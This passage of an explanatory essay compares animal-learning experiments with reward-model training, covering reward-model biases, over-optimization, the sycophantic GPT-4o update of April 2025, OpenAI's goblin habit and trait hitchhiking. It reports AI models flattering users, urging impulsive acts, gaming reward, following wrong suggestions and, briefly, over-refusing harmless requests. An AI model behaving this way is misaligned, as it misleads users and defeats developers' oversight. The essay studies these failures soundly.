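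The shift can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the position of the stimuli. In one experiment by Terrace that Gray describes, pigeons learned the distinction while hardly pecking at the unrewarded light, and showed no shift. In another, all four birds showed a shift after 30 training sessions, but only two did after 45 and one after 60. Gray's own experiment used lines instead of colors. Fifteen pigeons learned to peck at a vertical line and not at a tilted one, and none showed a peak shift. Three similar experiments had also failed to find a shift, although two other groups had found one with tilted lines. Gray warns that the effect may look more reliable in the literature than it is, because researchers seldom report negative results.

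The exception to peak shift most relevant to reward models involves side-by-side comparison. Hanson's birds saw one light at a time, but Gray reports that in a 1962 experiment by Honig, pigeons that saw the rewarded and unrewarded lights together showed no peak shift.

An animal that sees two stimuli together might learn a relation between them, such as "choose the larger". Psychologists test for this by offering a new pair. An animal that has learned to choose a square of 160 square centimeters over one of 100 may also choose 256 over 160, which is called transposition. Kuenne (1946), in *Experimental investigation of the relation of language to transposition*, explains how Spence's curves can predict this choice even if the animal has learned no relation, because the larger square may have the higher net value. But the curves also predict that the choice will reverse for pairs further from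 the training stimuli. In the color example, a bird should choose 544 nm over 550 nm, but 540 nm over 520 nm. A bird that had learned to choose the shorter wavelength would choose 520 nm from the second pair.

In *Effects of stimulus comparison during discrimination training*, Sachs (1969) trained six pigeons to distinguish angles. The three that could compare the angles side by side during training later chose more often by the relation between the angles, but their responses to single angles did not differ from those of the other three. The sample is small, but the result suggests that comparison can teach an animal something that does not show up in tests with single stimuli.

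People often use a rule. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 people to sort two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and showed unrelated patterns in between to make the greens hard to compare. Early in the test, people were most accurate on colors a little beyond the two they had learned. Later, they were more accurate the more extreme the color was. In a second experiment, people who had not noticed the difference between the greens during training showed the same change, while those who had noticed it were more accurate on more extreme colors from the start.

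Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, interfered with people's use of a rule. Accuracy rose toward the extremes when people could apply their rule throughout the test, but the shifted peak returned when the rule helped on only half of the trials.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a record of which answer people preferred. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the formula that most reward models use, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

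probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit a pair exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. The model can therefore learn from a pair that one answer is better than the other, but not that an answer already has enough of some quality.

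Suppose raters compare two comments on a poem, identical except that one contains one compliment and the other three, and prefer the one with three. In the simplest reward model, a comment's score is *w* times its number of compliments, so the two scores differ by 2*w*. The loss is 0.69 when *w* is 0, 0.13 when *w* is 1 and 0.02 when *w* is 2. It never reaches zero, so if raters always agreed, training would keep increasing *w* for as long as it ran.

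Real raters disagree. If 75 percent of them choose the answer with three compliments, the loss is lowest when σ(2*w*) = 0.75, which makes *w* about 0.55. But the model applies the same *w* to answers that nobody compared. For ten compliments against three, the difference in score is 7 × 0.55 = 3.85, so the model predicts that 98 percent of people would prefer the answer with ten.

A reward model does not have to be a straight line. It could subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the number *n* of compliments:

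score = w × n − v × n²

The difference between three compliments and one is now 2*w* − 8*v*, and many combinations of *w* and *v* give the same result.

| w | v | Predicted preference for three over one | Highest-scoring number of compliments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 75% | No limit |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 75% | 4.75 |
| 1.35 | 0.20 | 75% | About 3.4 |

All three models fit the comparison equally well, but they differ on whether ten compliments score higher than three. To settle this, the training data need a pair in which raters prefer the answer with less praise. If 75 percent of raters also prefer three compliments to five, the only solution is *w* = 1.65 and *v* = 0.275, and the score peaks at three. Having rejected answers on both sides of three compliments has the same effect as having unrewarded colors on both sides of the rewarded one in Spence's account.

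Without such pairs, the straight-line model behaves more like the people who had found a rule than like Hanson's pigeons. In Spence's account, the response must eventually decline because excitation fades with distance from the rewarded color, but nothing in the straight-line score produces a decline. Compliments also resemble Ghirlanda and Enquist's intense stimuli, since a longer string of them is more of the same thing. A large neural network can learn much more complicated scores, and how it scores responses beyond its training examples depends on the network and the rest of the data.

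Real pairs of answers also differ in many ways at once. If better answers tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself, even if the raters cared only about content.

### What audits of reward models have found

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of human preferences. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question so that it exaggerated the feature and changed as little else as possible. They then compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

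The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. People shown the same pairs preferred lists about as often. The reward models' choices differed most from people's on vague answers and unnecessary jargon, where they went against the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

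For flattering agreement with the user, the reward models favored the exaggerated version slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with people on about 41 percent of individual pairs. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges were much more biased, choosing the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

The researchers also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 training pairs. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 65.5 percent corresponds to a score about 0.64 higher for the answer with the list. If two answers are otherwise identical, even a small lead makes the reward model rank the one with the list first every time, whereas about a third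 of the raters would have chosen the other. The audit counted only which answer scored higher, not by how much, so its percentages can overstate how strongly a reward model favors a feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was rejected. The models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists and flattery, where the models had not been more biased than people before this training, disagreement rose by about four or five points. The improvements support the idea that the original data contained too few examples of exaggerated answers being rejected, at least for vagueness and jargon.

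Length is the best-known bias, and it is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people may prefer some of the added length, since thorough explanations tend to be longer than vague ones. A correlation between length and score is therefore weak evidence of bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 in tests of reward models trained to have no length bias, but also signs that this training had overcorrected.

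There is less evidence about tone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six features that might raise scores without improving the answers. They included redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

### A shifted peak or an endless slope

These audits show that reward models can favor exaggerated answers, but they do not show peak shift. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared an ordinary and an exaggerated version of each answer. If the exaggerated version scores higher, the score might still peak just beyond it, level off or keep rising with further exaggeration. No published experiment appears to test a reward model for peak shift directly, so the connection with Hanson's pigeons is an inference from the similarity in how they were trained.

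If the score peaks at five compliments, a policy trained against it loses reward by adding more. If the score keeps rising with each compliment, only something else, such as a KL penalty or a loss of quality elsewhere in the answer, keeps the policy from adding more.

Other neural networks can also respond more strongly to artificial stimuli than to natural ones. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a search for an image that would maximize a network's predicted activity in a brain area that responds to faces. The predicted response to the resulting image was about four times as strong as the response to a photograph of a face. This resembles a supernormal stimulus, but the network was not a reward model, and the image came from a deliberate search instead of a contrast between rewarded and unrewarded examples.

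Standard tests of reward models are unlikely to show whether a model prefers exaggerated answers, because they mostly check which of two existing answers scores higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a broad class of such tests cannot show whether correcting a bias will help or harm later training, because that depends on the policy training starts from.

Researchers could test for peak shift directly by training one reward model on pairs in which answers with three compliments beat answers with one, and a second model on pairs in which three beat five. Both models would then score otherwise identical answers containing zero to fifteen compliments. If reward models show peak shift, the first model's score should peak somewhat above three compliments and then fall, and the second model's should peak somewhat below three. If the first model's score is still rising at fifteen,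 its preference is open-ended over that range, unlike that of Hanson's pigeons, whose pecking declined past its peak.

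## When a learner overshoots what the trainer wanted

If a reward model's score rises with every added compliment, a language model trained on it can learn to flatter users far more than its developers intended. The extra effort of a bigger response restrains animals but not such a model. Experiments on how hard rats press a lever show how strong this restraint is and when it weakens.

### How hard rats press a lever

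Most lever experiments record only whether and when an animal presses. In 1959, the psychologist J. M. Notterman added a strain gauge to measure the peak force of each press. *The Effect of the Range of Forces Reinforced* (Samuels, 1973) summarizes this experiment and a larger series that Notterman published with D. E. Mintz in 1965.

| What earned food | How hard the rats pressed |
|---|---|
| Any press above a low minimum | Force fell toward the minimum and varied less |
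| Only presses above 16 grams, after an earlier minimum of 2.5 grams | Force rose |
| Presses above a minimum but below an upper limit | Force was lower than without the upper limit, and most common near the lower edge |
| Any press above a minimum, with more food for harder presses | Force did not rise |
| Nothing (extinction) | Force rose and varied more |

When a light press was enough, the rats learned to press lightly. According to Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, Notterman speculated that force would settle at roughly twice the minimum required, a margin he linked to how finely an animal can tell forces apart.

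The margin was often too small for every press to earn food. In the 1965 series, most rats settled at a level where only about 65 percent of their presses earned food, although they were strong enough to exceed the minimum every time. When food required a press of between 15 and 20 grams, the most common force was slightly below 15. In 1964, Herrick found a similar pattern in how far rats moved a lever. Most of their unrewarded presses fell just short of the required distance, so the errors were again mostly on the side that took less effort.

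Notterman and Mintz found that rats did not press harder when harder presses brought more food, even though they were physically able to. Filion, Fowler and Notterman later confirmed this. They also found that rats that no longer got free food before a session made up for the loss by pressing more often, not harder. So animals can save effort even when more effort would bring more food. The rats did press harder when light presses stopped bringing any food. Pressing more often may have been an easier way to get extra food.

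### When rats press harder than they need to

Rats also press harder when food is less likely. Notterman and Block used a light to signal whether presses would earn food, and the rats pressed less often but harder when it signaled no food. In one of Samuels' own experiments, rats had to press with 14 to 20 grams of force, and either all or half of the presses in that range earned food. Light presses became more common when he moved rats from half to all, but they did not become less common when he moved other rats from all to half.

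The increase in force during extinction may not have been a reaction to losing the food. Alessandri and Lattal note that Notterman's rats were returning toward the force they had used before training.

An animal can also keep pressing too hard after the force requirement drops. In *Response force under fixed-interval reinforcement*, Gollub and Lee (1966) set the minimum force for six rats at 22 grams, then 52, 22 and 7.4. After the 52-gram requirement, the rats' average force remained higher even after five weeks at the lower minimums. *Energetic and motor responses to increasing force requirements* (1991) raised the minimum for seven rats in ten steps, from about 6 to 56 grams. The rats pressed harder within 20 rewards of each increase, but their pressing changed only gradually when the minimum dropped back to 6 grams.

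People reduced their force much more readily in Alessandri and Lattal's experiment, in which students pressed a sensor with a thumb to earn points worth one cent each. For five students, the required range fell in steps from 100–125 percent of a personal reference force to 50–65 percent. They pressed more lightly as it fell, and by the last minute 85 to 100 percent of their responses were in the range. But these students earned nothing for a press above the range, whereas the rats still earned food for a heavy press after their minimum had dropped. Pressing too hard only wasted the rats' effort, which seems to have given them little incentive to change.

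### The policy that training aims for

In a language model, a more flattering answer takes no more effort than a plain one. If anything restrains the policy, it is usually the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes average reward minus this penalty is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Treat the probability of each answer as a quantity that training can adjust, as long as all the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This is true only if

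reward − β × ln(π ÷ π₀)

has the same value for every answer, and solving for π gives the formula.

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 2.7 times. If it scores 0.5 more, the ratio grows about 148 times.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) treat the starting policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. They point out that without the penalty, maximizing reward makes the distribution collapse onto whatever scores highest.

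### Why a slope causes overshoot and a target causes narrowing

Suppose *x* measures how complimentary an answer is, and is normally distributed across the starting policy's answers with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer wants somewhat warmer answers, at *x* = 1. The KL penalty has weight β = 0.1.

First suppose the reward is a slope, 0.2*x*, so that every additional bit of praise scores higher. The best policy is then

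exp(−x² ÷ 2) × exp(0.2x ÷ 0.1) ∝ exp(−(x − 2)² ÷ 2)

This is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The answers vary as much as before, but their average has moved twice as far as the developer wanted. About 84 percent of answers are now more complimentary than the developer's ideal, up from 16 percent.

Now suppose the reward has a target and falls off on both sides of it, as −0.2(*x* − 1)². The best policy becomes

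exp(−x² ÷ 2) × exp(−2(x − 1)²) ∝ exp(−(x − 0.8)² ÷ 0.4)

which has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. The average stops a little short of the target because the KL penalty pulls it back toward 0. But the variance is only a fifth of what it was, so the answers have become much more alike.

A weaker penalty makes both effects stronger. With β = 0.05, the slope moves the average to 4, while the target brings it to 0.89 and cuts the variance to 0.11. For a slope, the average moves by

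slope × starting variance ÷ β

so a trait that varied more at the start also moves further.

A slope can also cause narrowing if the trait has a limit. In the first section's invented example, 30, 40, 20 and 10 percent of answers contained zero, one, two and three compliments. If each compliment adds 0.2 to the reward and β is again 0.1, about 74 percent of answers will contain three compliments after training. The average rises from 1.1 to 2.7, and the variance falls by more than half because most answers are now at the maximum.

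A real network may also be unable to reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards only mark outputs as valid or invalid and β is small, a network that can't represent the ideal mixture of valid outputs tends to collapse onto a few of them. Variety may therefore shrink in practice even where the formula preserves it.

The lever with only a minimum force set a threshold, rather than a slope or a target. The equivalent for a model would be a reward of 1 for any answer with *x* of at least 1, and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, nearly all answers would pass, and their average *x* would be about 1.5. The policy would overshoot the minimum modestly, as a rat does when it presses somewhat harder than it must. Training would not push it further, because a higher *x* would earn no more reward.

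Effort pushes a rat toward the lightest press that works, whatever its earlier habits, but the KL penalty pushes a model toward its starting policy. If that policy was already too complimentary, the penalty helps keep the model that way.

### Why comparing rollouts keeps rewarding more than usual

Before training reaches its optimum, it moves in small steps, each based on how sampled answers compare. In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on how far its score is above or below its group's average. Suppose the reward rises linearly with *x*, and four answers have *x* values of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the values later rise to 4, 5, 5 and 6, the advantages stay the same. An answer with *x* = 2, which had the highest advantage early in training, would now get a strongly negative one.

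So the program keeps rewarding answers that are more complimentary than usual, even as the usual level rises. The busy mother in Skinner's example made her child louder in the same way. This process resembles shaping, except that nobody decides when the behavior has gone far enough. In the lever experiments, by contrast, the same press earned the same food from day to day unless the experimenter changed the rule.

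This pressure arises because more praise earns a higher score, not because the group average is subtracted. With any fixed baseline, the average update would point the same way. If the reward peaked at 1, the pressure would reverse once the answers passed that value. In the group with values of 4, 5, 5 and 6, the least complimentary answer would then have the highest advantage, +1.32.

When answers differ only in how complimentary they are, dividing by the standard deviation lets even a slight preference push the policy at full strength, because a slope of 0.002 produces the same advantages as a slope of 0.2. In the example with a starting variance of 1, either slope would act like a slope of 1. If the program applies the KL penalty separately from the advantages, as GRPO normally does, the average would settle at 10 instead of 2. Real answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, which widens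 the spread of scores, so praise accounts for less of the advantage.

### When the score rises but the answers get worse

In this example, the developer wants *x* = 1. An answer's true value is −0.2(*x* − 1)², but the reward model gives it a score of 0.2*x*. The table shows how both change as training moves the average *x* and leaves the variance at 1.

| Average *x* | KL from the start | Gain in score | Gain in true value |
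|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

At first the score and the true value rise together. But when the average reaches 2, where training with β = 0.1 would stop, the true value is no higher than it was under the starting policy, even though the score has doubled since the true value peaked.

Researchers call this over-optimization. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. An over-optimized policy may earn high scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer reflect what people want.

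Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

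They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

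reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × ln d)

The constants *a* and *c* depend partly on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

The true value in the compliments example has the same form as the best-of-*n* curve, about *d* × (0.57 − 0.4*d*). The example's score rises in proportion to *d*, as the proxy scores roughly did at high KL. A proxy with a slope is therefore enough to produce such a curve, but the similarity doesn't show that this happened in the experiment.

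If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent random noise, optimizing it would waste some effort on the noise. But Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly standard assumptions about that noise, the gold score would still keep rising. A decline requires either unusual noise or a proxy that goes wrong in some other way as optimization continues.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model did not over-optimize noticeably more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would have, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

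The gold model was only a stand-in for people. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. A policy trained against one reward model also scored higher on the other until about 150,000 training samples. After that, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. But if both halves contained the same bias, such as a preference for flattery, comparing the two reward models would not reveal it.

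### What later work added

More recent research suggests that the proxy's errors matter most among the answers it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models with errors in different parts of the range. When the errors involve the best answers, performance can look acceptable at low KL but collapses as KL grows. When a reward model ranks the top 10 percent of answers correctly and misjudges the rest, performance quickly approaches the ideal as KL increases.

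The formula for the best policy contains an exponential that favors the highest-scoring answers so strongly that errors in scoring other answers have little effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third is the worst, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest score. The reward model looks reliable at first because the third output makes up only 2 percent of outputs. Strong optimization then shifts probability to it. Very complimentary answers could be like the third output, because a pretrained model may write too few of them for raters to have rejected many.

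Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, and the possible gain has an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. If *K* is the smaller of the two terms, the limit is σ√(2*K*). The slope example reaches this limit when the slope is also the true reward, since moving the average by 2 standard deviations produces a KL divergence of 2.

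The other term reflects the limited information in the comparisons. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller allowance gives up possible improvement, while a larger one risks over-optimization.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and *M* = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy achieved closely followed the square root of ln *M*, which grows by only about 40 percent over this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* without the square root fit almost as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed sample instead of training a policy, so the result may not carry over exactly to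 reinforcement learning.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, also deteriorate at high KL. It adds that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Overshoot in released products is harder to study because outsiders rarely know what the developer rewarded. In 2023, for example, some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Lambert says the developers' guidelines for the data helped determine how cautious the models became, so he considers it inaccurate to blame the problem on too much training on human feedback, as many people did.

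A better-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing the user. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear enough for OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

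OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

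In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favor agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The earlier example shows how such a combination could work. With only the target reward, −0.2(*x* − 1)², the average settles at 0.8. Adding a slope of 0.2*x* for user approval moves it to 1.2, past the target. If the developer also halves the weight of the target reward, the average rises to 1.33. OpenAI published no such figures, and its description would fit equally well if the new signal peaked at too high a value of *x*.

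Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behavior. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. No evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called that decision wrong.

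The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they partly relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its A/B test measures, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of flattering answers, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the reward.

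*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

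## How a trait rewarded in one setting spreads to others

Suppose a dog gets sausage for lifting its paw when its owner says "paw". If the dog lifts its paw after that word and not otherwise, the word has stimulus control over the behavior. Early in training this control is usually loose. The dog may also lift its paw when a visitor says "paw", or when the owner says "pause", although it has never been given food for either. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization. The owner may want the dog to respond to the visitor but not to "pause", but giving it sausage when it responds to the owner's "paw" doesn't teach it that difference.

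For a language model, the cue is usually something in the prompt, such as an instruction to be playful. A trait that developers reward under one prompt can also appear under others, as happened with the mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models.

### Why rewarded behavior appears under similar cues

The bell curves that explain peak shift also describe ordinary generalization. In the earlier example, reward at 550 nanometers produced an excitation of 0.882 at 560, so a pigeon that has never seen 560 should respond to it at 88 percent of full strength. After the bird has pecked at 560 without getting food, inhibition lowers its response there to about 68 percent of its response at 550, and stronger inhibition would lower it further. The bird learns the boundary only from experience with the unrewarded color, but with enough experience the boundary can be sharp, as it was for Page and Neuringer's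 pigeons, whose pecking depended on key color.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Rewarding an answer to prompt A changes those weights, which also changes the probability of the same answer to prompt B. For a small step, the update rule from the first section gives

change in ln π(answer | B) ≈ step size × advantage × G

G is the gradient of ln π(answer | A) multiplied weight by weight with the gradient of ln π(answer | B), then summed over all the weights. If the two probabilities depend on different weights, G is zero and rewarding the answer under A doesn't affect it under B. If the same weight changes make the answer more likely under both prompts, G is positive and rewarding the answer under A also strengthens it under B. G probably tends to be larger for similar prompts, much as a pigeon's trained response spreads more to similar colors, but the answer's probabilities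 under two prompts that look quite different to a person can still depend on many of the same weights.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

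The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation, called for enthusiasm about science and "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

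The system prompt's instruction to be whimsical explained some of this. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

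That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Both rates should grow in proportion if the reward mostly changed something that the two kinds of prompt share. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 percent of answers with the playful prompt and 0.01 percent without it, and training raises the logit for goblins by 1 in both cases. The rates then nearly triple, to about 2.7 percent and 0.027 percent, and goblins are still about a hundred times as common with the prompt. If training had changed only weights that have no effect without the playful prompt, the second rate would have stayed at 0.01 percent. These rates are invented because OpenAI published the changes in relative terms.

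### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI describes a second way the habit could spread. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. After the playful style had earned reward, more rollouts mentioned goblins. Fine-tuning on some of these rollouts made the model more likely to mention goblins in the next ones.

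When a model is fine-tuned on reused answers, it learns to imitate their mentions of goblins as well as the qualities that made the answers worth reusing. The habit then no longer needs the reward that started it, unlike a common behavior that grows within one task. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

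OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The company attributes the drop to the retirement, which suggests that the system prompt still controlled much of the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy from the comparison. GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause of the habit.

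OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins from later training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins in Codex, where employees had quickly noticed them. It also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who want the creatures back. Such an instruction suppresses the habit in conversations that include it, but does not change the weights that produce the habit.

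### How strong the goblin evidence is

OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, so the best-supported part of the account is that the Nerdy reward favored creature words. However, the 76.2 percent figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

The spread beyond Nerdy is inferred from the parallel rise. Another reward that favored whimsical language under every prompt could have produced the same pattern, and OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward. A general fashion in internet text is a less likely cause, because it should have affected all prompts more evenly, and the goblins were concentrated under Nerdy. The goblins that appeared elsewhere could still have had a smaller, separate cause. OpenAI writes only that the evidence taken together suggests transfer.

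There is even less evidence about how much the reused rollouts contributed. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that GPT-5.5 had examples to imitate, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained on filtered data. Researchers could separate the explanations by training two pairs of models from the same checkpoint and counting mentions of goblins in responses to ordinary prompts. One pair would differ only in whether the Nerdy reward was present, and the other only in whether the fine-tuning data contained goblins.

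### Traits that accompany the rewarded one

OpenAI wanted playfulness and got goblins because the two tended to occur together in the outputs that scored well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, it takes the form

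change in the trait's average = covariance(w, s)

Here *s* is how much of the trait an output contains, and *w* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If 10 percent of answers mention a goblin and a step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average, the covariance of *s* and *w* is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the share rises to 15 percent. This happens even if the goblin is not the reason those answers scored higher. Soubki and colleagues compare this to the silver foxes bred by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

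The researchers tested the idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They did three training runs of 100 updates each per condition. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured how often changing the suggestion changed the answer.

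| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, following a suggestion that is right 25 percent of the time earns no more reward than guessing. When suggestions were right more often than that, following them often produced the correct answer, so reward strengthened the habit of following suggestions as well as the habit of answering correctly. The model then also followed suggestions on questions where they were wrong. It was capable of doing the arithmetic, since training without suggestions brought it to 99 percent correct. Identical conditions led to different habits in different runs, as with the small groups in Geodesic's simulations.

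The Price equation matched the measured change in the habit to within 0.016 by the end of training, averaged over the runs in each condition. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues applied the equation to 15 features of a model's internal activity while the model learned to solve word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Both changes leveled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve.

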